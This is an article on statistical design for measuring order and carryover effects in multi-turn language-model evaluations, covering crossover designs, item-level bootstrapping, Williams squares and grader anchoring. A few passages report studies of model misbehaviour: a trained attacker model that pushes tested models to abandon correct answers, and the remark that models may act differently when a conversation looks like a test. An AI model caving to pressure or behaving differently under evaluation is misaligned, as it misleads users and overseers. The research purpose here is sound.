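An item is one test question, and its term is how far that question usually scores above or below the average. The condition is what the evaluator deliberately varies in the question itself, such as whether the user mentions a profession. The position term is the effect of the history's length, the carryover term is the effect of its content, and chance is the variation between repeated runs.

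Evaluators can easily mistake a change in the items for an order effect. Temkit had three models judge 21 items in a single conversation, starting with seven that deserved a yes, followed by seven borderline cases and then seven that deserved a no. The share of no answers rose from 7% at the start to 100% by the fourteenth position. Temkit attributes this rise to the models' own earlier answers, but a grader with no memory would also give more no answers as the items got worse. Compared with the cold arm, the overall shift in this order was small and not statistically significant.

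A crossover with two orders has a related problem. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model answers questions about drug doses more often when the user claims to be a nurse. The user asks both versions in every conversation, with the nurse version first in half of them and the plain version first in the other half. The table shows invented answer rates.

| | First question | Second question |
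|---|---|---|
| Nurse version first | 60% (nurse) | 52% (plain) |
| Plain version first | 40% (plain) | 56% (nurse) |

The nurse version leads the plain version by 60 − 52 = 8 points when it comes first and by 56 − 40 = 16 when it comes second, an average of 12. The lead is 60 − 40 = 20 points when neither version has anything before it. One explanation is that when the plain version comes second, the user's claim to be a nurse is still in the history. If coming second lowers any rate by 4 points and the earlier claim adds 16, the plain version scores 40 − 4 + 16 = 52%, as in the table.

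The same four numbers also fit an explanation with no carryover. The claim may matter less later in a conversation, adding 20 points to the first question but only 4 to the second (56 − 52). The biostatistician Reed describes this confusion between carryover and other effects of the sequence as the most serious criticism of the two-order design. More conversations in the same two orders would make the four numbers more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

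Cold arms for the two versions measure the 20-point effect without carryover, and the first column of the table already contains their rates. In a medical trial, that column would compare different patients, but a language model can answer the same items in both versions. To explain the second column, the evaluator can put filler before the plain version. A rate of 36% would mean that coming second lowers the rate by 4 points and that the claim carries over. A rate of 52% would mean that the plain version scores higher in second place even without an earlier claim to be a nurse.

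Medical researchers can use a measurement from before either treatment in a similar way. Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues (2023), in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease*, simulated trials with 32 patients in which the treatment's true effect was 2 points and its carryover was 1 point. The standard analysis, which assumes no carryover, gave an average estimate of 1.5. This fell short by half of the carryover, just as the average in the nurse example fell short by half of 16 points. An analysis with a baseline measurement and a carryover term gave the correct average of 2.0, but it detected the effect in 43% of the simulated trials, compared with 61% for the standard analysis.

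Because of such drawbacks, Penn State's statistics course page *Disadvantages* advises preventing the problem through the design instead of correcting for it afterwards. Reed describes one option, which is to add two sequences that each give one treatment twice. This works less well for language models, because a user who repeats a question may seem to be rejecting the first answer.

Medical statisticians also usually ignore carryover from any treatment before the most recent one. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* says designs that allow for it are too cumbersome to be practical. Ignoring it is risky for a model that reads the entire history before each answer. Temkit placed five one-sided verdicts at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end, or spread throughout. The two models in this test shifted by almost the same amount each time (36, 39 and 38 points).

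### More items or more repeats?

A real test usually has many probes, because an effect on one question about email is weak evidence of an effect on other questions. For each item, the evaluator subtracts the rate in the cold arm from the rate in the history arm, then averages these paired differences to estimate the effect. Subtracting item by item removes the item term from the model above, since an easy question is easy in both arms. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same method for comparing two models. In one of Miller's examples, where the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

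The average is still uncertain for two reasons. The history may affect some items more than others, and each rate comes from a limited number of runs. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of s across items, and the evaluator runs each of n items K times per arm, with rates near p. Then

standard error = √[(s² + 2p(1 − p)/K) / n].

With s = 0.25, p = 0.3, 60 items and 10 repeats, this is √[(0.0625 + 0.042)/60] = 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points. The table compares two ways to reduce it.

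| Items | Repeats per arm | Total runs in two arms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 1,200 | 4.2 points |
| 60 | 100 | 12,000 | 3.3 points |
| 120 | 10 | 2,400 | 3.0 points |

Doubling the items reduces the standard error more than running ten times as many repeats, and it takes a fifth as many runs. Even unlimited repeats of 60 items would leave a standard error of 0.25/√60, or 3.2 points.

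With a standard error of 4.2 points, the 15-point effect in the email example has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 23 points. The 8-point effect of filler would reach statistical significance only about half the time, so an evaluator who finds no significant difference between the cold and filler arms can't conclude that length has no effect.

Jordan's data show the same pattern. With 60 items, increasing the repeats from 1 to 10 narrowed the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5 from ±12.9 to ±8.6 points. With 10 repeats, increasing the items from 10 to 60 narrowed it from ±19.4 to ±8.7.

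In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the chance variation in answers was usually larger than the variation between questions, so repeats were well worth running. This is compatible with the previous result, although it seems to be the opposite, because the first few repeats remove most of the chance variation. Jordan's figures imply that chance made up about 60% of the variance for Opus 5 with one repeat but about 15% with ten.

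Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a shortcut for removing chance, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. In a true-or-false test where the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a temperature of zero rounds each probability to 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions and makes every answer look as saturated as those Kang found in Qwen3-4B.

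### Testing by item

Counting every answer as a separate data point can make a result look far more certain than it is. Temkit's main analysis had 8,387 measurements but only 63 items, and Temkit estimates that the measurements carried as much information as about 870 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. It treats all rewordings of one question as a single unit, since a model that changes its answer to one wording will probably change its answer to the others.

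Bootstrapping by item gives a confidence interval that allows for this. For a test with 60 items, a program draws 60 items at random, allowing repeats, includes all the runs for each one, and averages the paired differences. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. This can change a conclusion. When Temkit's models judged whether online comments were appropriate, an ordinary test gave a p-value below one in ten million, but the bootstrap interval just reached zero. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many independent items, because the standard formula works well enough.

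A sign-flip test gives a p-value for the same paired differences. If the history has no effect, each item's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The program flips the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

In Jordan's study, asking a harmless question first changed Claude Opus 4.8's answer rate on only four of the 60 items, all downwards. Four items can move up or down in 16 combinations, and two of these (all down or all up) are as extreme as the observed result, so the p-value is 2/16 = 0.125. That is the lowest p-value possible with four changed items, so no result could have been significant.

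Each additional comparison raises the chance of a false positive. Five arms allow ten pairwise comparisons for each model. In 20 independent comparisons with no real effect, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons. Holm's correction, which Jordan used, multiplies the smallest p-value by the full number, the next smallest by one fewer and so on, and stops at the first result that is not below 0.05. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, only the first stays below 0.05 under Bonferroni's correction (0.03, 0.06 and 0.09), but all three do under Holm's (0.03, 0.04 and 0.03).

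Either correction must count every comparison the evaluator ran. *evalci* (2026) describes software that does this automatically, so that a researcher cannot correct only for the comparisons that look interesting.

### False alarms that statistics may miss

Comparing two cold runs is a good test of the whole procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar check, which compares two samples from the same model. The method it builds on also used cases with a known effect. For an order-effect test, such a case could be a history in which the user tells the model to answer no to everything. If the procedure finds an effect between two cold runs, or misses the effect of that instruction, there is little reason to trust its other results.

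Choosing items by their results can also create an apparent effect where none exists. For the benchmark part of the study, Jordan took requests that a model had refused once, asked each one four more times, and kept those that the model sometimes answered and sometimes refused. The models answered 42.3% of the time in these selection runs, but only 23.1% of the time when Jordan asked the same requests again with no earlier turns.

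This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. A request that a model answers 10% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one answer in four attempts. If it gets one, its measured rate is at least 25% and it stays in the test. If Jordan had used the selection runs as the cold arm, a history with no influence would have seemed to lower the rate by about 19 points. Evaluators can avoid this by selecting items with one set of runs and measuring every arm, including the cold one, with new runs.

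A company may also update a model in the middle of a test. Temkit warns that the names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 may later refer to an updated version without notice. If all the cold runs happen on Monday and all the history runs on Thursday, an update on Wednesday will look like an order effect. Mixing the runs from all arms at random spreads the update across them, and a few more cold runs at the end may reveal the update.

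### Order effects in the grader

Order can also affect the grader, whether a person or a model. A model may give equally good answers in two arms and still receive different scores because the grader has read different histories. When a grader scores many answers in a single conversation, its earlier verdicts can also influence later ones.

Temkit's main experiment measured the second problem with twelve models that judged code, online comments and meals. The models saw each item either in the cold arm or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts that were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly mixed. The majority verdict differed from the cold arm in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The figure was 29.3% for code and 6.4% for meals. The shifts were larger on borderline items, where the model's cold answers had varied. The number of earlier verdicts made almost no difference.

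Temkit seems to make a sign error in describing the overall shift as a move towards no. By the paper's formula, the scores mean that the models said yes more often after all three kinds of history. In the two models whose token probabilities Temkit measured, a run of mostly no verdicts also raised the probability of yes. The graders may therefore have become more lenient after any series of verdicts, instead of copying the earlier ones. The 15.3% figure does not depend on the direction of the shift.

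A single earlier score can influence a grader. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models rate 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one arm, the researchers added a note that described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which they had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. The note lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, but Llama-3.1-8B's by only 0.01. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

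The presence of the note seemed to matter much more than the exact value of the previous score. Kapetanovic and colleagues also asked the grader to reason step by step and warned it to disregard the note, but neither reduced the effect on ratings. An evaluator should therefore remove earlier scores from the grader's input, since telling the grader to ignore them may not work.

If an earlier conversation makes a model's answers longer, its scores may rise although the answers are no better, even when the grader never sees that conversation. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, model graders had a bias of 17.3% towards longer replies, compared with 12.9% for people. Reporting the average answer length in each arm makes this problem easier to notice.

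In most tests of order effects, the grader should see only the probe and the final answer, as Jordan's judges did, without knowing which arm the answer came from. It should also grade each answer in a fresh conversation.

The grader needs the whole conversation when the quality being scored depends on more than one turn. The last reply alone doesn't show whether it contradicts an earlier turn, or whether a travel plan stays within the budget the user set five turns earlier.

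In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared several ways for people to rate chatbots. Choosing between two whole conversations worked best when the differences emerged only after several turns. Choosing between two possible replies at each turn was better for measuring how performance changed during a conversation. They also cite psychological research in which people gave extra weight to what came first or last, so a rating of a whole conversation may not reflect all of its turns equally.

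Showing a model grader more turns does not necessarily make it less fair. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured how many places higher a model ranked its own medical conversations than outside judges did. Across eight models, this bias did not consistently rise or fall as graders saw more turns, although GPT-5.6 Sol's grew from 0.77 places with two turns to 1.20 with eight.

If the grader needs to see the conversation history, an evaluator can test the grader separately by attaching an identical final answer to the history from each arm. If the answer deserves the same score after either history, any score difference comes from the grader.

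## How can order be controlled, and when should it be left in?

Evaluators can remove the influence of earlier questions by starting a fresh conversation for each one, or spread it evenly across questions by varying their order. They can also keep the influence but make it the same for every model by using an identical conversation history. Each method has drawbacks, and the right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to claim about the model.

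### A fresh conversation for every question

A fresh conversation removes carryover and position effects completely, because the context contains no earlier turns. The most obvious drawback is the expense of repeating the instructions and any background material in every request. *SCBO* estimates the cost of predicting each respondent's answer to each question in the World Values Survey, which takes 25 million separate requests. On average, each request has 491 tokens of repeated material and 71 tokens for the question. At list prices, all the requests together would cost at least $11,126 with GPT-6 Astra and $58,552 with Claude Fable 5. The extra cost is trivial for a safety test with 200 short questions, so it matters mainly for very large surveys.

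A more serious drawback of asking every question in a fresh conversation is that it misses behaviour that appears only over several turns. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) compared how five models answered questions about images with and without the earlier conversation. One measure of hallucination (describing things that are not in the image) was 11.7 percentage points higher when the earlier conversation was included. The models tended to repeat and extend their earlier claims instead of describing something new.

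Models can score higher when questions share a conversation than when each question starts a new one. Qing, Mao and Gong (2026), in *StochasT*, tested two small vision-language models on sets of questions about the same picture. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 55.5% when each question came alone and 58.2% when the questions shared a conversation, and LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 43.7% to 46.8%. The earlier turns may have contained useful information about the picture.

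### Random and balanced orders

When several questions have to be asked in the same conversation, the evaluator can reshuffle them for each run. Over many runs, each question will come early or late about equally often. With only a few runs, chance can leave large imbalances. For example, in four random orders of four questions, there is a 32% chance that a given question never comes first. Shuffling once and reusing that order for every run is no better than any other fixed order.

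Counterbalancing assigns question orders systematically instead of at random. Running every possible order takes 24 conversations for four questions and more than 3.6 million for ten. A Latin square needs only as many orders as there are questions, and puts each question in each position exactly once. The simplest version moves the first question to the end each time, which gives ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. However, B directly follows A in three of these four conversations, while C never does. If A influences the next answer, that influence will therefore affect the answer to B.

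A Williams square balances which question directly follows which. For four questions, the orders are ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, so every question directly follows every other exactly once. To build the square, the evaluator writes the first row as ABDC (first, second, last, third), then moves every letter one step along the alphabet for each new row, with D going back to A. An odd number of questions generally needs twice as many orders as questions.

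The square also puts every question somewhere before every other in exactly two of the four conversations, because CDBA is ABDC backwards and DACB is BCAD backwards. This balance matters for language models because turns from much earlier can have as much influence as recent ones, as Temkit found with graders. The square does not balance every distance, though. A comes two places before B and D, but never two places before C.

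Balancing spreads an influence around without removing it. Suppose the model says yes to each of the four questions 40% of the time in the cold arm. Question A raises the chance of a yes to whatever comes directly after it by 20 points, and nothing else has any influence. The yes rates are then:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation 1 | A 40% | B 60% | D 40% | C 40% |
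| Conversation 2 | B 40% | C 40% | A 40% | D 60% |
| Conversation 3 | C 40% | D 40% | B 40% | A 40% |
| Conversation 4 | D 40% | A 40% | C 60% | B 40% |

A raises B, C and D equally, to an average of 45% each, so comparing those three is fair. But all three averages are 5 points above the cold rate, and the yes rate for answers directly after A is still 20 points too high. A never follows itself, so it averages 40% and wrongly appears to get fewer yes answers than the others.

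A strongly balanced design, in which each question also follows itself, corrects that last problem. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* explains that repeating the last treatment in each sequence makes a balanced design strongly balanced. Here the orders would be ABDCC, BCADD, CDBAA and DACBB, and all four questions would average 44%. Repeating a question can itself change a language model's answer, so adding a cold arm is usually a better solution for these models.

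Researchers already use Williams squares in studies with people. In *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, each participant rated 372 sentences in an order that balanced the transitions between sentence types. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen language models to interpret psychotherapy cases. Each prompt listed ten schools of therapy in an order set by a Williams square of ten, which controlled for the order of options, not the order of turns.

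Qing and colleagues applied a balanced square to turns. Averaged over all the orders, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 57.3% of the questions correctly, but it answered only 38.5% correctly in every order. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 45.7% and 27.7%. A balanced average can therefore hide many answers that change from one order to another. Chance could account for some of these changes. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent run, it will be right in all of four runs only 66% of the time, whatever the order. Repeating a single order the same number of times would show how much of the instability comes from chance.

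When the number of questions is odd, Qing and colleagues add an unscored request to describe the image briefly, which avoids doubling the number of orders. They also warn against using the method when the turns depend strongly on one another. A request to "make it shorter" means nothing as the first message, so a conversation about editing a letter has few sensible orders to balance.

### Copying a conversation or cutting it short

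Copying a conversation at a chosen turn keeps everything before that point the same, so the evaluator can change one thing and see what follows. The later turns are harder to handle because recorded user messages cannot respond to new replies. Li and colleagues, for example, replaced earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's recorded messages while the model wrote new replies. If the original model had asked which city the user meant, the next recorded message would still be "Leeds", even if the new reply contained no question. The results therefore leave out any effect that a changed reply would have had by changing what the user said next.

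The evaluator also needs to rerun an unedited copy. When Li and colleagues edited single replies, they chose conversations in which the model had done badly, and a failed conversation may succeed on a second attempt by luck. Comparing the edited version with the original would count that luck as an effect of the edit. So for 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, they ran edited and unedited copies from the same point. Copies with one edited reply scored 0.085 higher on average than unedited copies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 219 edits, 57 helped, 127 made no difference and 35 did harm.

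Even a copied conversation does not always continue the same way. Li and colleagues took the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more at a temperature of zero. Only 43 of the 60 edits gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times. Some regression to the mean is likely because they chose the largest effects, but an evaluator who ran each edit only once would not have seen that the results varied.

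Truncating the history removes some earlier turns and keeps the rest. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three models on 48 maths problems that the user revealed over several turns. The models read the whole conversation in one arm and only the user's messages in the other. Without its own replies, GPT-4o-mini solved 43 problems instead of 33, and Mistral-7B solved 17 instead of 3. Llama-4 Scout rose from 41 to 46, but the difference was not significant. With the whole conversation, Mistral-7B tended to keep asking for more information even after the user had given the last piece. Removing the replies also shortens the conversation and moves the user's messages closer together, so Şenol does not attribute the whole gain to removing the replies' content.

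A second experiment used 100-turn conversations in which the models had to keep track of quantities such as budgets and warehouse stock. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions got no harder. When a correct summary of the current figures replaced the history, accuracy was 52 to 59 points higher. That is a good reason for a product to keep such figures outside the conversation, but it does little to explain why accuracy fell, because the summary is shorter than the history, contains none of the model's mistakes and gives the right figures all at once. The summary also came from a program that always had the correct figures, which a real product might not have.

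Cutting the conversation history can remove useful work as well as mistakes. In the study by Li and colleagues, replacing all the earlier replies with "Acknowledged" turned 303 of 595 failures into successes on tasks marked right or wrong, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. If a product sends its model the full conversation, a test that truncates the conversation doesn't measure how that product behaves in use.

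### Fixed or live histories

With a fixed history, the evaluator can compare models after the same turns. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to isolate the last turn. Its conversations have up to eight user messages on related topics, each of which makes sense by itself. GPT-4 wrote the replies in between, and the tested model answers only the final message. The model also answers that message without the earlier conversation, and GPT-4.1 judges which answer is better. A win rate of 50% would mean that the conversation made no overall difference.

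| | Wins for the answer given after a conversation |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0% |

Most of the models did worse after a conversation, even though the last message contained everything they needed. GPT-5 Chat scored best when Graf and colleagues compared the models' answers with GPT-4's, but it lost more to its own cold answers, given without the earlier conversation, than GPT-5.2 did to its own. The comparison with cold answers does not adjust for length, so a model that writes shorter answers later in a conversation could lose partly for that reason. There is also no control with unrelated filler turns, so the effect of related questions can't be separated from the effect of a longer conversation.

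A fixed history may suit some models better than others. Graf and colleagues checked this by having the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo write the earlier replies. The scores of six versions of Olmo 3 7B changed by no more than 2 points, and their ranking stayed almost the same. But six versions of one model are likely to react similarly to a change in the history.

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, found clearer differences in role-play, where a model speaks as a fictional character. They took five real conversations, kept the user's messages and the plot, and rewrote the character's replies in a vivid version and a dull one. Four models then continued both. On a five-point scale, their replies averaged 4.64 after the vivid history and 4.30 after the dull one. The gap was 0.57 for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 0.10 for GPT-5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Gemini 2.5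 Pro after the vivid history and lower after the dull one, though by just 0.01 points. They also report that scores were 0.21 higher after the vivid history and 0.13 lower after the dull one than after the original. Those figures are less reliable because the original score comes from one shared set of replies, not from the four models.

They conclude that each model should help create its own conversation. To make these conversations realistic, they trained five simulated users, each on 732 to 858 examples from one real person's conversations, and let them talk freely with sixteen models. When a judge model had to pick the human message from a pair, it chose the simulated one 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It chose messages from an ordinary model instructed to play the user only 18% of the time. Even with live histories, two complete rounds of conversations ranked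 the sixteen models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99). However, the real people had all been talking to the same DeepSeek model, so their simulated versions may react less realistically to other models.

Live conversations can also adapt to a model's weaknesses. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed test cases from public benchmarks with messages from a small Qwen model that was rewarded during training whenever the tested model failed. In one task, the user wrongly disputes a correct answer, and the tested model fails if it backs down. In the other, it fails if it forgets a preference the user has mentioned, such as a diet. The table shows how often each method produced a failure, using the better of two adaptive versions.

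| | Disputed answer, fixed | Disputed answer, adaptive | Forgotten preference, fixed | Forgotten preference, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.6% | 58.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 51.6% | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0% | 51.6% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0% | 43.8% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.4% | 20.6% | 5.0% | 16.2% |

With the fixed cases alone, the four newer models would have appeared to have almost no problem with disputed answers, but the adaptive messages revealed one. For forgotten preferences, the fixed cases revealed more failures in the three smaller models than the adaptive messages did, though there were only 20 fixed cases.

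Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker to cause failures, separately against each model and on the same 73 disputed questions they used for the test, so the adaptive percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use. An untrained version of the attacker made the models back down in less than 3% of cases. Most of the effect therefore came from the training rather than from having a model write the user's messages.

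Fixed conversation histories are better for comparing models, while live conversations are better for finding out what can happen in use. An evaluator can combine them by searching for failures with adaptive conversations, then saving those conversations and replaying them to every model. The saved conversations should come from several models, since a conversation tailored to one model's weaknesses would put that model at a disadvantage.

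### Using one answer to improve the next

Sometimes researchers want earlier answers to influence later ones. *SCBO* describes a September 2026 method for predicting how real people would answer survey questions they haven't been asked. A model receives a person's demographic profile and some of their real answers, then predicts a group of related answers in one reply. The model starts with the questions most similar to those the person has already answered. Correctly predicting how important religion is to someone, for example, may help it predict their view of same-sex marriage.

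The researchers tested four models on four large surveys, with three different amounts of information about each person. Grouping questions in a prompt, instead of asking one per prompt, raised accuracy in 46 of the 48 combinations, and the prompts used about 58% fewer tokens. The gains were modest. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 50.6% to 54.3% on the World Values Survey when it had one real answer per question. Some of the gain may come from the model being able to use more of the person's real answers for each question when questions are grouped, rather than from its earlier predictions.

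Accuracy fell when the researchers put the questions in random order, and fell further when they grouped unrelated questions together. The random version also shuffled the real answers, so question order may not explain all of that loss.

This use of carryover makes sense because people's real answers are related too. But it would be risky if a researcher wanted to measure how closely two attitudes are related, because a model that infers one answer from the other could make the link look stronger than it is in the population.

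### An error to remove or a behaviour to measure?

Evaluators disagree about whether an order effect is a flaw in the test or a fact about the model. Qing and colleagues hold that a model should answer a question about an image correctly whether the question comes alone or in the middle of a conversation, so an answer that changes with the order is a mistake. Zhu, Du and colleagues see a role-playing conversation as something the user and the model create together, so removing the history would remove what they want to test. Both positions are reasonable, because the content of a photograph doesn't depend on the previous question, while a character's next line should depend on what has already been said.

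The choice therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The model knows these facts | A fresh conversation for each question |
| The model's average on this questionnaire does not favour one order | Balanced orders, with the result for each |
| The new version handles this situation better than the old one | The same fixed history for both versions |
| The model keeps to a correct answer under pressure | The pressure left in, with a cold arm for comparison |
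| Users of this product get safe answers in long conversations | Live histories that resemble real use |

Using evidence for one claim to support another can mislead. For example, a high safety score from fresh conversations is weak evidence of how safely a model will behave fifty messages into a real one. A model that gives a wrong answer after ten turns of pressure may also still answer correctly without that pressure.

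Leaving the order in does not guarantee natural behaviour, since a model may behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. Repeating a probe within one conversation may make it look more like a test, although this is an inference, not a measured result.

### What to disclose

Other researchers can repeat a sequence only if they know exactly what the model read. Şenol packed the whole context into each request, switched off the provider's memory features and stored the records, so that others can reconstruct every history. A report on a test with several turns should include:

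- **The model and its settings.** This means the dated version, the system prompt, the temperature, and whether reasoning and memory were on. Armstrong found that order effects can differ between releases and system prompts, so a model's general name is not enough.
- **Every turn, in the order sent.** The report should also say who wrote each reply. Kang specifies the exact letter placed in the history as the first answer, and the explanation of the letters that came with every question.
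- **The orders.** Readers need the full list, how the evaluator chose it, any random seed and the number of runs for each order.
- **The simulated user, if there was one.** Its model, instructions and stopping rule matter, but so do the complete transcripts, because the same instructions will not produce the same conversation twice.
- **Results for each order.** An average alone can hide opposite effects.
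- **The grader's view and any changes to the plan.** Vega-Barbas and colleagues, for example, disclose that they doubled the limit on answer length after finding that it cut off two of the models.
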